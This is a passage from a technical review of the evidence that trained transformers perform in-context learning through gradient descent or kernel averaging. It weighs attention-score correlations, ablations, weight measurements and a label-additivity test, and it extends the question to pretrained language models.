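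The evidence about the estimator is weaker. For linear targets, least squares and the Gaussian average are nearly tied, with a difference of 0.02 against a standard deviation of about 0.25 between prompts. The Gaussian average even had a positive correlation with the scores more often, in 4,737 prompts compared with 4,563 for least squares. Shen and colleagues attribute the near-tie to both kernels depending on the same directions. A correlation can therefore show which directions are relevant even when it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

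For nonlinear targets, the gap between 0.76 and 0.51 is much larger, but part of it may come from the architecture. Softmax scores are positive and sum to one, like the weights in a Gaussian average, whereas least squares can give examples negative weights. Measuring the same correlations in an untrained network would show how much of the gap comes from training.

Two estimators can also have perfectly correlated weights and make different predictions. Suppose one gives four examples the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The correlation is 1, but if the first example has label 1 and the others have label 0, the first estimator predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.28. Shen and colleagues also fixed the width of the Gaussian in advance, so even a network that computed a Gaussian average would have a correlation below 1 if it used a different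 width.

Another problem is that the last layer's scores multiply whatever the earlier layers have written into the columns, which may no longer be the original labels. The derivative of the prediction with respect to each label would be better to compare, because it includes the effect of every layer. The last layer's weights would allow a further check. For a Gaussian average over two directions, the part of M that compares inputs should have rank two and pick out those directions, if the earlier layers leave the inputs unchanged.

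Shen and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer that exactly computes the Gaussian average over the relevant directions. The bound on the error from a finite context is the same as for low-dimensional surfaces, except that the number of relevant directions replaces the surface's dimension. With α = 1, the bound is $n^{-1/2}$ for two directions, compared with $n^{-2/7}$ for five.

The construction needs one head per example, or 16 for these prompts, so the trained network, which has only one head, cannot contain it. The network could still compute the same average in another way. The bound has a second term, for limited training data, of order $nD^2\log(nD\,T)/\sqrt{T}$, where D is the input dimension and T is the number of training tasks. For the 50,000 tasks in the experiment, this term is about 27, ignoring constants, while the trained network's squared error was 0.0023. The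 bound is therefore too loose to be useful for this network. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not prove that training finds their construction.

### Which rival explanations each method excludes

The methods differ in how many alternative algorithms they can rule out. The table lists them by the strength of the evidence they provide about a network's mechanism, from weakest to strongest.

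| Method | Explanations it can exclude | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | Algorithms that predict differently on the tested prompts | Any algorithm with the same predictions there |
| Attention scores | Similarity measures that use the wrong directions | Kernels that rank the examples similarly, and work done by other layers |
| Ablation | Algorithms that do not need the removed part | Every algorithm that does need it |
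| Weights | Other kernels, and scores that are not kernels, in the layers measured | Different accounts of how the layers work together |

When targets are nonlinear, matching outputs is weak evidence that a trained model runs a particular algorithm, because very different networks can be equally accurate. In the experiments of Hsu and colleagues, ReLU and softmax models had similar errors on random polynomials. Comparing slopes as well as predictions helps somewhat, because it tests whether two algorithms agree near each query as well as at it, though still only on the sampled prompts. Dragutinović and colleagues, following von Oswald and colleagues, also compared how each class probability changes in the trained network and in a gradient step when the query moves slightly.

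A trained model's outputs can rule out a theory of which algorithm it runs. Functional gradient descent on squared error is linear in the labels when the attention scores depend only on the inputs. So if one set of labels gives a prediction of 2 and another set, with the same inputs, gives 3, then adding the two labels for each input must give a prediction of 5. If a trained model fails this test, it isn't running this form of the algorithm with any kernel, any step sizes or any changes to the inputs that don't depend on the labels. Passing the test doesn't rule out any of these versions.

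Ablation shows whether a network depends on a component, which an attention map or correlation can only suggest. The algorithms it can rule out depend on the component removed. The cubic ablation of Sun and colleagues, for example, could not distinguish block-coordinate descent from other algorithms. A more specific test is to replace a trained component with the one the theory predicts and measure the loss again. Von Oswald and colleagues did something similar for linear targets when they averaged trained and constructed weights.

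The weight measurements of Cheng and colleagues rule out the most alternatives, because the weights of a network that compared inputs along the wrong directions would have been far from the predicted form. But they rule out this much because the architecture was restricted. In a standard transformer, earlier attention and feed-forward layers would already have changed the columns that the matrix M acts on, so a small distance from the predicted form would be much weaker evidence for the predicted algorithm.

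### Departures from gradient descent

Several of the trained networks discussed earlier depart from plain gradient descent. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, for example, a layer trained to match the output of ordinary gradient descent learned the normalised version instead. A researcher who knew only the training target and saw a small error might miss this, but it can be seen in the weights. Two numbers in the weights describe the algorithm. The first rescales the inputs, and the ratio of the second to the first sets the learning rate. The first never reaches exactly 1, but the interpretation holds because the layer still takes an exact normalised step on slightly rescaled inputs.

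Defenders of the gradient-descent account can reply that such departures are still variants of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their models' changes to the inputs as a curvature correction, and Dragutinović and colleagues call their softmax step a kernel gradient step with a context-adaptive learning rate. These descriptions are accurate and useful, since they predict how the networks behave on new prompts. The classifiers that subtract the labels of distant examples are harder to describe as gradient descent, because their scores aren't a valid kernel.

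But the account explains nothing if it allows too many variants. If a network predicts $\sum_i a_iy_i$ on a single prompt with distinct inputs, for some weights $a_i$, we can define a kernel that equals $a_i$ between example $i$ and the query, 0 between different examples, and a constant $c$ between any point and itself. Its matrix has eigenvalues $c$ and $c\pm\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$, so the kernel is valid whenever $c$ is large enough. One functional gradient step from zero, with step size 1, gives exactly the network's prediction.

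Every prediction that is linear in the labels is a gradient step in some RKHS if we can choose a new kernel for each prompt. The claim that a network runs functional gradient descent is therefore informative only if one kernel, or one simple rule for adapting the kernel, works for many prompts. A researcher can test this by fitting the kernel and step sizes on some prompts and then predicting the network's outputs on others, including prompts with different lengths and input distributions.

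### Pretrained language models

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that pretrained language models also perform gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) both examine this proposal. It is much harder to check by reading the weights of a pretrained language model than those of a small regression model.

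The score function is usually softmax, so that condition holds. But an example in a text prompt can span many tokens, and earlier layers transform the examples before a later layer compares them. The feed-forward layers usually have no closed algebraic form. The distribution of tasks is also unknown, because the training text mixes an unknown number of tasks in unknown proportions, so we can't use it to derive the predicted weights or the Bayes predictor.

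Evidence from outputs and activations is easier to get but needs careful controls. An update that resembles a gradient step is weak evidence unless the resemblance is stronger than in an untrained network with the same architecture. The comparison also depends on the loss. A language model predicts token probabilities, so the natural comparison is with gradient descent on cross-entropy, whose residuals are nonlinear in the current prediction, so the label-addition test above wouldn't apply.

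Bilinear models may make the algorithm easier to read from the weights, because they can learn from ordinary text but their weights have a closed algebraic form. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention on the Pile, a large text dataset, and compared its weights at different stages of training. Researchers could give such a model regression or classification prompts, calculate from its weights how each example affects the prediction, and check whether a single kernel accounts for these effects.
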